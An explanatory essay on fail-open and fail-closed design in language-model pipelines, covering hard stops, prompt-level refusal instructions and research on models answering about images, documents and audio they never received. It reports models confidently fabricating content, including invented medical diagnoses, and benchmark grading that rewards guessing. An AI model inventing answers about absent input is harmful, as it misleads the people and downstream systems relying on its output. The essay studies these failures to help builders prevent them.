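# Fail-closed and fail-open behaviour in language-model pipelines: when a system should refuse for lack of input

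## What failing open and failing closed mean in a language-model pipeline

In engineering, a system fails open if it keeps operating after something in it breaks, and fails closed if it stops. The Coder Cafe's *Fail open fail closed*, a short introduction for software engineers, describes failing open as putting availability ahead of control, and failing closed as the reverse.

Anyone who builds software around a language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, faces the same choice. The model is usually one step in a chain. One program collects a document, another extracts its text, the model writes a summary or a decision, and another program files the result or sends it to somebody. Sooner or later the document turns out blank, an upload breaks off halfway, or a database returns nothing. The chain can then stop or carry on. Carrying on is easy with a language model,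 because models will often write a fluent answer about material they never received.

### A door that loses power

Neither behaviour is right in general, as electric door locks show. Some locks need current to stay shut, so they open in a power cut, while others need current to open, so they stay shut. Derek Gunny, an engineer at the security-equipment company Verkada, says the trade calls the first kind "fail safe" and the second "fail secure". A fire exit should open in a power cut because people may be trapped behind it, but a bank vault should stay shut because a thief might cut the power and nobody's life depends on getting in.

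The same door may need to fail closed for one use and fail open for another. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review of some classic security rules, gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets insiders leave in an emergency. The right default therefore depends more on the use, and the harm that goes with it, than on the door. This is often true of software too. An insurer whose system cannot read a claim should hold back the decision letter but still accept the claim and record the date it arrived, because turning it away could make the customer miss a deadline.

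When an input or a check fails, a language-model pipeline fails closed if it withholds its output or action, and fails open if it carries on as if nothing were wrong. "Open" and "closed" are better terms than "safe" because they describe only what the system does, whereas "fail-safe" has conflicting meanings. For a locksmith, a fail-safe lock opens when it fails. In computer security, the term has meant roughly the reverse since the 1970s, which is to deny access when in doubt. Google's chapter on designing resilient systems uses the locksmiths' sense, pairing "failing open" with "safe" and "failing closed" with "secure".

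### Fail-safe defaults and their successors

The security usage comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on controlling access to stored information. In a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a computer-security course, the tutorial states the rule of fail-safe defaults as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" and credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this rule, nobody has access by default, and the system grants it only under specified conditions. The alternative is to give everyone access except in listed cases.

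The passage gives two main reasons against the list of exclusions. First, the designers of a large system will think too little about some objects, and any they overlook are open to everyone. Second, a faulty permission rule tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people detect quickly, while a faulty exclusion rule tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

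A pipeline built on exclusion stops only for the bad files its builders thought of, such as a corrupt PDF or a file over the size limit. It processes a valid file containing one blank page because nobody thought to exclude it. A pipeline built on permission goes ahead only when the file contains enough, for instance a minimum number of legible words, so it stops at the blank page even if nobody foresaw it.

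The argument that wrongful refusals are easier to detect applies less well to language-model pipelines. It rests on experience with access control, not measurements, and it assumes that someone is waiting for access and will notice being refused. If a pipeline runs overnight and nobody counts its outputs, a wrongly stopped document can go unnoticed as easily as a wrongly processed one.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that MITRE maintains, has had an entry for failing open since 2008. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers products whose design makes them fall back, on an error, to a less secure state than others available to them. According to the entry, designers usually want the product to "fail functional", which keeps down administration and support costs. Its example is a network switch, which uses a table of addresses to send traffic only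 to the port where it belongs. If an attacker floods the table until it overflows, the switch may start sending traffic to every port, which keeps the network working but also lets an eavesdropper receive the traffic.

The catalogue doesn't show how common the fault is. MITRE notes that people rarely report design faults publicly because such faults are hard to fix. GCVE's *CWE-636*, a vulnerability database's page for the same weakness, listed 129 vulnerabilities in August 2026. A recent one concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost "could fall open when channel type was missing". (GitHub later withdrew that advisory as a duplicate of another.) This is a clear case of missing input, since a single absent field triggered the fault.

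OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists CWE-636 under the tenth category of the 2025 edition, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a software vendor's guide to the release candidate, describes the category as new and covering 24 weakness types. The subject itself is older, since MITRE also files CWE-636 under "Improper Error Handling" in OWASP's 2004 list.

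Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) paraphrases the category as covering applications that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't identify it when it happens, or respond to it badly. This description fits a blank document better than CWE-636 does. A pipeline that writes a letter about an empty page has failed to identify the page as empty, but it has let no intruder in, and calling its state "less secure" is a stretch.

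Even within security, denial is disputed as a universal default. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that designers have always read the 1975 principle as "deny access", and that this may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. Some language-model pipelines have the same difficulty. For example, a pipeline might read patients' messages and alert a nurse to the urgent ones. If a message arrives garbled and the pipeline simply withholds its output, the harm is that the nurse gets no alert. Stopping is acceptable in this case only if it also sends the message to a person.

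### Guardrails, stops and what follows a stop

A pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step feeds the next and at least one step is a language model. A guardrail is any check on what enters or leaves a model. A guardrail is soft if the pipeline can continue without satisfying the check. Examples include a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to refuse when the document is empty, and a warning that the software logs before continuing.

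A hard stop is a check in ordinary code that prevents the next step from running. For example, a few lines of code can count the characters in the extracted text and skip the model call if there are fewer than fifty. Fifty characters is a crude minimum input threshold. Such a threshold defines what input must be present, how much of it is needed, and how good it must be before a step may act.

Whether a check is hard or soft depends on whether code enforces its result, not on how sophisticated the check is. Some builders use a second language model, called a model judge, to grade each draft before it goes out. If code blocks every draft with a low grade, the pipeline has a hard stop, though the judge may still grade wrongly. If the grade only appears on a dashboard, the guardrail is soft, no matter how good the judge is.

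The refusal path is the status the pipeline records after a stop, the message it sends, and the person or team that takes over the case. Some stops will be false refusals, meaning that the input would have supported a correct result. A builder who raises the threshold should expect more of these.

"Refusal" has a better-known meaning in work on language models, where a model declines to help with malware or a weapon because the request is harmful. A model that declines because it lacks the information to answer is abstaining. Both can produce the same message, such as "I can't help with that", but they call for different responses. After an abstention, the customer can send the scan again so that the model can answer, whereas a better scan won't make a harmful request acceptable. A pipeline that records both under one status will give some users useless advice. Refusal for lack of input covers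 only abstentions and stops.

### When the input fails and when the check fails

Builders can easily confuse a failed input with a failed check, and the two need different remedies. When a scan is blank, the check counts zero characters and gives a clear verdict. If the service that counts characters times out, it returns no verdict, and the scan may be perfectly good.

Published engineering advice includes examples of both failing open and failing closed. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* covers bad input to a running service, such as a new configuration file that arrives empty or cut short. It recommends checking for such input, for instance with an alert when the new file is smaller than the last one by some percentage. The service should keep running on its previous configuration until a person approves the new data. The guidance accepts that a service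 may be "overly permissive or overly simplistic" if that keeps it running.

Google's resilience chapter gives the example of an access control list, the record of who may use what, that fails to load. A system built for reliability then defaults to "allow all", while one built for security defaults to "deny all". According to the chapter, these aims clearly conflict, and each organisation should first decide the minimum security it will accept and only then look for ways to keep critical functions running.

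The advice on empty configuration files, to fall back on the previous version, applies to only some of the inputs to a language-model pipeline. It works for material that all cases share, such as a library of policy clauses. If the library's nightly update comes through empty, the pipeline can keep using the old data. But a customer's claim has no previous version to fall back on, because the claim processed before it belongs to someone else. If the claim is missing, the pipeline can only stop or go on without it.

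### A blank scan at an insurer

This example uses an invented insurer and invented numbers. The insurer's pipeline takes an uploaded claim, extracts the text, retrieves the relevant policy clauses, has a language model draft a decision, and sends the letter. It handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 2%, or 200, arrive with no readable text. The prompt tells the model to refuse these claims, and it does so 60% of the time. A wrong letter costs the insurer $200, handling a claim by hand costs $5, and a delay costs $0.50. The delay cost matters mostly when a check breaks and claims have to wait for it.

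Suppose a customer puts the form into the scanner face down. The upload step confirms that the PDF is the right file type and not too large, then stores it. The file is valid, but it shows only a blank white page.

The extraction step runs character recognition on the picture, finds no characters and returns an empty string. In most programming languages, that is normal text with a length of zero.

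The retrieval step puts this text after a fixed heading, "Claim description", and searches the policy for similar clauses. It always returns the five most similar, however poor the match. In this case, one of them is about water damage.

The drafting step assembles a prompt from the instructions, the customer's name, the five genuine clauses, and a heading with nothing under it. The model does not refuse four times in ten, and this is one of those times. It writes that the policy excludes the water damage described in the claim, and it cites the clause correctly.

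The sending step confirms that there is an address and that the letter is not empty. Both are true, and the letter goes out.

The log shows five completed steps and no errors. Each step checked the form of its input (file type, size, an address), but none checked whether the file contained a claim. The pipeline has failed open, and monitoring for crashes will not detect the failure.

The table compares three designs on the month's 200 blank claims. It assumes that every letter about a blank scan is wrong, and that the pipeline recognises the model's refusals and passes those claims to a clerk.

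| Design | Wrong letters | Claims handled by hand | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 200 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 80 | 120 | $16,600 |
| Hard stop after extraction | 0 | 200 | $1,000 |

The last row also assumes that the check never stops a readable claim. A real check sometimes will, and each false refusal costs $5. But the hard stop would have to refuse 3,120 of the 9,800 readable claims each month, nearly a third, before it cost as much as the instruction.

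This comparison depends on what a wrong output and a refusal each cost. If the pipeline only suggested keywords for an internal archive, a wrong suggestion might cost five cents, and sending 200 blank pages to a clerk would cost $1,000 to avoid $10 of damage. Failing open would then be cheaper than sending the pages to a clerk, but stopping and leaving the keyword field empty would be cheaper still.

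## What models do when the input is empty, missing or damaged

The 60% refusal rate for blank claims in the insurer example was an assumption. Researchers have measured real rates by removing a picture, a document or the speech in a recording, leaving the request unchanged, and counting how often a model still answers. In most of these tests, models answer more often than they decline, though the rates depend heavily on the kind of input, the wording of the request and how the researchers count answers.

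### Images that never arrived

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. To see what they do without the picture, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as radiology, birds, satellite views and handwriting. They sent the questions as text with no image attached and no other instructions. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. (OpenAI has also tested its own models with the images removed.)

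The researchers use the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. They had GPT-5 judge every response and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The models invented specific details. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report under the usual headings and reported no abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook features. All of these answers would have passed a check on format or fluency.

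The mirage rate rose when the researchers added a common kind of evaluation instruction, which told the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Builders add such instructions to keep a model from making things up. The instructions may well help when there is an image, but without one they imply that visual evidence exists.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. Pipeline software may generate such a line from the upload record without checking the file. If the upload then fails, the prompt will list an image that the model doesn't have.

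Asadi and colleagues used the models through their APIs, as pipelines do. In the companies' chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, which the researchers take as a sign of extra guardrails. The attachment line removed most of that advantage. A builder who tests a missing image in a chat app may therefore see better behaviour than the pipeline will get.

### Invented diagnoses and correct answers

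Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request with 200 different random seeds. Many responses said "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

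The prompt encouraged this with a false statement that one image was attached and a request for a "final diagnosis", which may itself suggest that something is wrong. A clinic therefore can't use the test to estimate how often an ordinary failed upload would produce a false cancer diagnosis, but the test does show that builders can't assume invented output will be bland.

Other invented answers are correct, which makes a missing image harder to detect. The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 (44%) right without the images and 61.5% right with them, so it kept about 71% of its score.

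The 70–80% figure overstates how much the models can work out from the question alone, because the researchers' ratio doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. A guesser has a one-in-five chance of being right on a question with five options, and a one-in-two chance on a yes-or-no question.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect lost images. If a pipeline that answers questions like those in MicroVQA lost 2% of its images, its accuracy would fall from 61.5% to about 61.1%, and few people would investigate a drop that small.

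Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, even though the questions were the same. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two. The researchers suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists, using hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference and that they haven't identified the mechanism. A pipeline that detects a failed upload can at least tell the model, which behaves differently when the prompt states that the image is missing.

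The reliability of the headline rate depends partly on the judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which describes a way to train models to turn down blank and mismatched images, compared two model judges with human labels and found that both overestimated how often mirages occurred. GPT-5 may not have made the same mistake when judging the Stanford tests, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

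### Black images and images from the wrong case

A pipeline can also deliver a blank picture or one that belongs to somebody else. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, handle such pictures while developing a detector for mirages. They paired each question with four images: the right one, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from a different field, and a plain black one. The questions covered ten areas, including X-rays, scanned documents and video.

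They report that the models, without the detector, had mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. These numbers look lower than they are. The rate is the number of bad images that a model answered about, divided by all the images, and a quarter of the images were the right ones. A model that never declined would therefore score 75%. Multiplying by four-thirds gives the share of bad images that a model answered about:

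| Model | Reported mirage rate | Share of bad images answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OV-Qwen2-7B, MiniCPM-V-2.6, InternVL2-8B | 75.0% | 100% |

The figures combine black images with wrong ones, so they don't show how models handle a black image alone. GPT-4o mini checked the answers only for uncertainty. Some of the wrong images from the same field may also have supported an answer by chance. But with a measured rate of 97%, these problems would have to be very large for the true rate to be acceptable to a builder.

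### Missing, wrong and badly scanned documents

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) presents FailSafeQA, the most direct test with text. The benchmark has 220 tasks built from the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator, and most tasks include more than 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of report. The researchers tested 24 models on these tasks and spoiled the document in three ways.

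The missing-document test used a prompt that introduced the report but didn't include it, as might happen after a failed upload. The irrelevant-document test paired each question with a randomly chosen report that had been checked by hand to make sure it didn't contain the answer. The simulated bad scans had characters deleted, replaced and inserted, with an error probability of up to 10% per character.

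Models were supposed to decline when the document was missing or irrelevant. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded each response from 1 to 6, and a 4 or higher counted as a proper refusal. A model that warned about the missing document but answered anyway failed with a 2 or 3. The paper calls the failures fabrication, which is stronger than the scoring supports, because some of those answers carried a warning. The strict rule makes sense for a pipeline, since a later step may extract the answer and drop the warning.

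Six of the 24 models show the pattern. The last two columns combine missing and irrelevant documents.

| Model | Refused, document missing | Refused, document irrelevant | Refused, questions | Refused, writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68% | 89% | 82% | 55% |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct | 66% | 95% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 66% | 81% | 77% | 46% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 51% | 67% | 63% | 27% |
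| GPT-4o | 43% | 52% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 51% | 39% | 20% |

When the document was missing, the 24 models refused 46% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 21% to 68%. Only eight models reached the 60% assumed for the insurer. When the document was irrelevant, the average was 61%, and every model except Llama-3.1-70B refused more often than it did with no document. Llama-3.1-70B refused 46% of the time with an irrelevant document and 47% with none.

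Kamble and colleagues didn't test why models do worse when a report is missing than when the wrong report is supplied, but the difference between the prompts may explain it. If someone asks why revenue rose in 2017 and the report describes a different company, the report conflicts with the question. An empty slot creates no such conflict, and the words around it still imply that a report is there. People also often ask models questions without attaching anything and expect an answer from general knowledge, so a prompt with an empty slot may resemble an ordinary request.

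Kamble and colleagues point out that software can detect a failed upload before it calls the model, but can't detect an irrelevant document in the same way. The models did worst on failed uploads, which are the easiest case for code to catch.

All 24 models also refused less often when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. One likely reason is that a model can fill a blog post with plausible general sentences, but a question about a particular figure can't be answered without that figure. The researchers suggest first asking the model a question to extract the facts, then having it write from the answer, though they didn't test this. Only 17% of the tasks, about 37, involved writing, so the size of the gap for any one model is uncertain. Still, the evidence suggests that writing tasks, such as the insurer's decision letter, are riskier.

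Bad scans call for a different response, because the damaged text usually still contained the answer. The models gave acceptable answers 83–98% of the time with clean documents and 69–95% with damaged ones. GPT-4o stayed at 95%, while the small Phi-3-mini fell from 86% to 69%. A pipeline that stopped at every messy scan would produce many false refusals. But the simulated errors were scattered through the text, so these results don't cover scans that lose a whole page or the one column of figures that matters.

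Writer, the company that ran the study, makes Palmyra-Fin, which had the best overall refusal score. Palmyra-Fin's lead came from the tests with irrelevant documents, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better when the document was missing. The judge is also a Qwen model and was one of the 24 models tested. These facts don't show that the scores are wrong, but the study is worth repeating independently.

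The models in FailSafeQA are also old, from early 2025 or before. The newer evidence comes mostly from tests with images. Miah and colleagues included questions about scanned documents and infographics, so their results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 cover some document work. These results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but they can't show whether a current model would refuse an empty text document more than 46% of the time.

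Documents can also lose part of their content. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes programs that extract only the main body of a Word file and drop headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In its example, a model's summary of a manual omits the pressure limit, which was outside the main body, and gives no sign that anything is missing. A model can't abstain because of missing text if it has no reason to expect that text.

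### Speech recognisers that hear silence

A pipeline that summarises phone calls usually starts by transcribing them, often with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper's large-v3 version. He ran this version on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. It wrote words for 61.9% of the 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of the 600 clips of music and 89.9% of the 1,168 clips of other sounds. None of its transcripts were empty, though some contained only a full stop.

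The room-tone sample is small, and Zolkepli turned off a feature that makes Whisper retry doubtful transcripts, so a pipeline that keeps it on may do better. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports a lower rate from a much larger experiment, in which Whisper produced letters or numbers in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on sounds without speech. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that experiment also used large-v3.

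Zolkepli says that published hallucination rates can differ more than tenfold depending on whether researchers count only words or any output. The difference is smaller in his own results, where large-v3's rate on room tone is 61.9% counting only words and 100% counting any output. Rates also vary with the sounds tested. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), which classifies clips using Whisper's internal confidence scores, reports test rates for large-v3 from 73.6% to 95.2% across four collections of sounds. A larger model doesn't necessarily hallucinate less, since on one collection of city noises the rate was 95.2% for large-v3 and 67.0% for the much smaller Whisper small.

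Zolkepli attributes the behaviour to Whisper's design. One part of Whisper turns sound into numbers, and a language model turns those numbers into text. When the sound contains little evidence, the language model produces sentences that its training made likely, often stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". In the larger experiment, 1,270 recurring outputs made up about two-thirds of all the invented transcripts.

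The overall rate of invented text is much lower when recordings contain some speech, as most real ones do. Zolkepli reports that Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used in research on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they added violence. The rate was higher for speakers who paused for longer, so a low average can hide a much higher risk for some users.

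Making a speech recogniser less likely to write words when nobody is speaking can cause false refusals, in which it leaves out real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, had trained further on data that included audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases people actually said, against 69.8% for the OpenAI model he compares it with. He then trained a version on clips without speech and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the stock phrases. This version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings with no voice in them.

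Models can answer some questions about a recording without receiving it, as they can with images. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) reports a test in which silence replaced the recordings in the MMAU benchmark. Five models still averaged 49.8%, compared with 25.5% for random guessing. In a later test on the same benchmark, reported in *Mizar* (2026), silence lowered two small models' scores by only 5.8 and 8.2 percentage points. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model received the recording.

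Some models do correctly report that a clip contains no speech. *MECAT* (2025) includes several models' answers to two such clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech in either, while MiMo-Audio-Instruct described a man saying "Thank you" in one. Two clips are too few to establish a rate. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes the same split on unintelligible audio, with many models writing fluent transcripts and some abstaining. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests a related problem, in which the recording is present but doesn't support a claim made about it, and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash still went wrong in more than 30% of its responses.

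### Blank pages and illegible text

The insurer's case involves a blank page, and there is little published evidence on how models handle one. *olmOCR 2* (2025) reports a fault in the first version of a model that reads scanned pages. A bug had removed every blank page from the training material, so the model was never trained to handle them and made up text when it was given one. The developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, but they don't report how often the fault occurred. Their benchmark score didn't change after the fix, so a builder could not have relied on it to detect the problem. The closest measured case is the black images tested by Miah and colleagues, who don't report those results separately.

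This affects the insurer's hard stop, which relies on character recognition returning nothing for a blank page. A vision-language model may return a fluent paragraph for the same page, and Whisper may return a polite sentence for a silent call. A check that counts characters would let this invented text through, so the pipeline would also have to examine the page or audio itself before a model turns it into text.

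When a page is damaged, a vision-language model uses context to fill in what it can't see, so its output may look clean. The garbled letters in FailSafeQA's simulated scans at least let a later step detect that something went wrong. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that relying on language patterns helps with ordinary documents but can become a liability when a page has badly deteriorated.

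Training can reduce such inventions. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test with degraded documents and a fairly small model trained to decline where the text is unclear. The model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on accuracy free of invented text. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result is better evidence of what training can do than of how current models read a smudged form.

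### Rates by type of input

The rates below come from different tests and shouldn't be ranked against each other. The document figures include answers given with a warning, while the absent-image figures exclude any answer that expressed uncertainty.

| Input | What researchers removed or changed | How often models carried on | Models and their dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (Asadi and colleagues) | Removed the image | Over 60% on average; 90–100% for most models with a common evaluation instruction | Leading models, mostly from 2025 |
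| Image (Miah and colleagues) | Replaced it with a black or unrelated image | 76–100% | 14 models, 2023 to 2026 |
| Text document (Kamble and colleagues) | Removed the document | 32–79% | 24 models, 2024 to early 2025 |
| Text document (Kamble and colleagues) | Replaced it with an irrelevant one | 5–68% | The same 24 models |
| Text document (Kamble and colleagues) | Added scanning errors | Answering was correct here; 69–95% of answers were acceptable | The same 24 models |
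| Speech (Zolkepli) | Used room tone, music or other sounds | 61.9%, 97.0% and 89.9% | Whisper large-v3, from a family that dates from 2022 |
| Speech (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*) | Used sounds without speech | 40.3% | Whisper large-v3 |
| Scanned page (*olmOCR 2*) | Used blank pages | Invented text, at an unreported rate | First version of olmOCR, 2025 |

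## Why an instruction to refuse does not reliably stop output

Many builders respond to failure rates like these by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "If no document is attached, say so and do not answer." This often helps, but it leaves the decision to the model, and both the model's training and the rest of the prompt push it towards answering.

### Refusal as one more kind of answer

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating this until it picks a marker that ends the reply. The process is the same whether the prompt contains a ten-page claim or an empty heading, with no separate step that checks the input and halts. The model declines only if training or the wording of the prompt makes "I can't see a claim" more probable than "Your policy excludes".

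Even a correct refusal doesn't stop the pipeline, because the software that called the model receives it as text, like any other output. In an insurer's pipeline, for example, the sending step will post the refusal to the customer as a decision letter unless code recognises it as a refusal.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate a huge collection of text and gives it little reason to refuse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but would imitate the text very badly. A good imitation includes specific statements, even about things like birthdays, where the training text has no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays after pretraining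 alone. A stranger's insurance claim is harder still, since nothing the model has read determines what the claim contained.

An instruction to answer only when sure doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This illustrates a weakness of the instruction, which works only if the model can detect whether it has the answer. The test was one question to one model in May 2025, so it doesn't establish a failure rate.

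Kalai and colleagues don't think guessing is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A model can learn to decline, and whether it does depends largely on what the later stages of training reward.

### What grading rewards

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing each answer correctly, it will score about 20 points more over 100 questions by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

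Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the 20% guess, this gives:

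| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Even a small penalty would change the incentive. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the 20% guess scores the same on average as abstaining, and with any larger penalty it scores less.

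Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information. Human ratings may also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns to produce what they prefer.

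Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer, as happens when a pipeline's retrieval step finds nothing.

This argument proves which behaviour maximises a score, but not how much of any model's behaviour comes from the scoring. It also fits some missing inputs better than others. When a question about a missing chart has five answer options, a guess has a real chance of being right, so the usual grading rewards guessing. A guess about the contents of a blank claim is almost never right, so guessing and abstaining both score about zero, and the grading only fails to discourage invention. A model that has learned to answer when unsure may also do so when a claim is blank, but that is a further assumption.

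The same arithmetic shows how far a benchmark's incentives can be from a builder's. A correct automatic letter saves the insurer the $5 cost of handling a claim by hand. A wrong letter costs $200, which is $195 more than handling the claim by hand. The insurer should therefore want a letter only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right, whereas a benchmark without penalties has a threshold of zero. The builder could write "answer only if you are more than 97.5% confident" in the prompt. But Kalai and colleagues say that existing models may or may not adjust their answers to a stated threshold, so this would be another soft guardrail.

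### Inputs that training leaves out

Developers typically train a vision-language model on examples that each contain an image, a question and an answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which measures how improbable the correct answers are under the model, averaged over the examples. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that if every example includes the right image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do without one. Two models could have identical losses even though one always declines when an upload fails and the other always invents an answer.

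The paper's Proposition 2 then supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = the sum, over possible images, of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model in effect answers about that image. Statisticians call replacing a missing value with a likely one imputation. As an invented example, suppose 70% of the training images that come with "Which bone is broken?" show a broken wrist, 20% an ankle and 10% a collarbone. A model that imputed the missing X-ray would give "wrist" a probability of about 70%. Imputation could also explain the alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues found, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something notable.

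The point about the loss follows from its definition, but the averaging is an assumption. The researchers tested part of the account by training one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different sets of examples. They measured how often it answered as if a bad image were valid and how often it declined to answer about a good one.

| Examples used in the extra training | Answered, all bad images | Answered, blank images | Answered, wrong image from the same field | Declined, good images |
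|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Good images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Good and blank images | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Good images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| Good, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

Further training on only good images more than doubled the rate. A company that adapts a model to its own documents, using only complete and correct ones, could have the same problem. Training on blank examples taught the model to decline blank images but not wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about a real image also left the rate high. These results support the claim that a model has to be trained on a particular kind of bad input to learn to decline it, but they don't show that the model fills the gap by averaging over likely images.

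Not every model's training has this gap. OpenAI has trained models on requests with the image removed, so the argument applies less to them.

### Adding the missing cases to training

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes a remedy called TIDE, which has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language so that it matches a question to the right image rather than to wrong ones. The second shows the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and decline in the other three cases.

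The researchers ran this training 15 times on ten models and tested each result on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered 45.0–88.2% of the bad images as if they were valid, and afterwards 2.9–18.1%. Most of the improvement appears to come from the second stage. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6% of the bad images this way, up from 45.0% before training.

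The improvement was greatest for the most obvious faults. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images from the same field. A pipeline that attaches another patient's chest X-ray would still often get a confident report.

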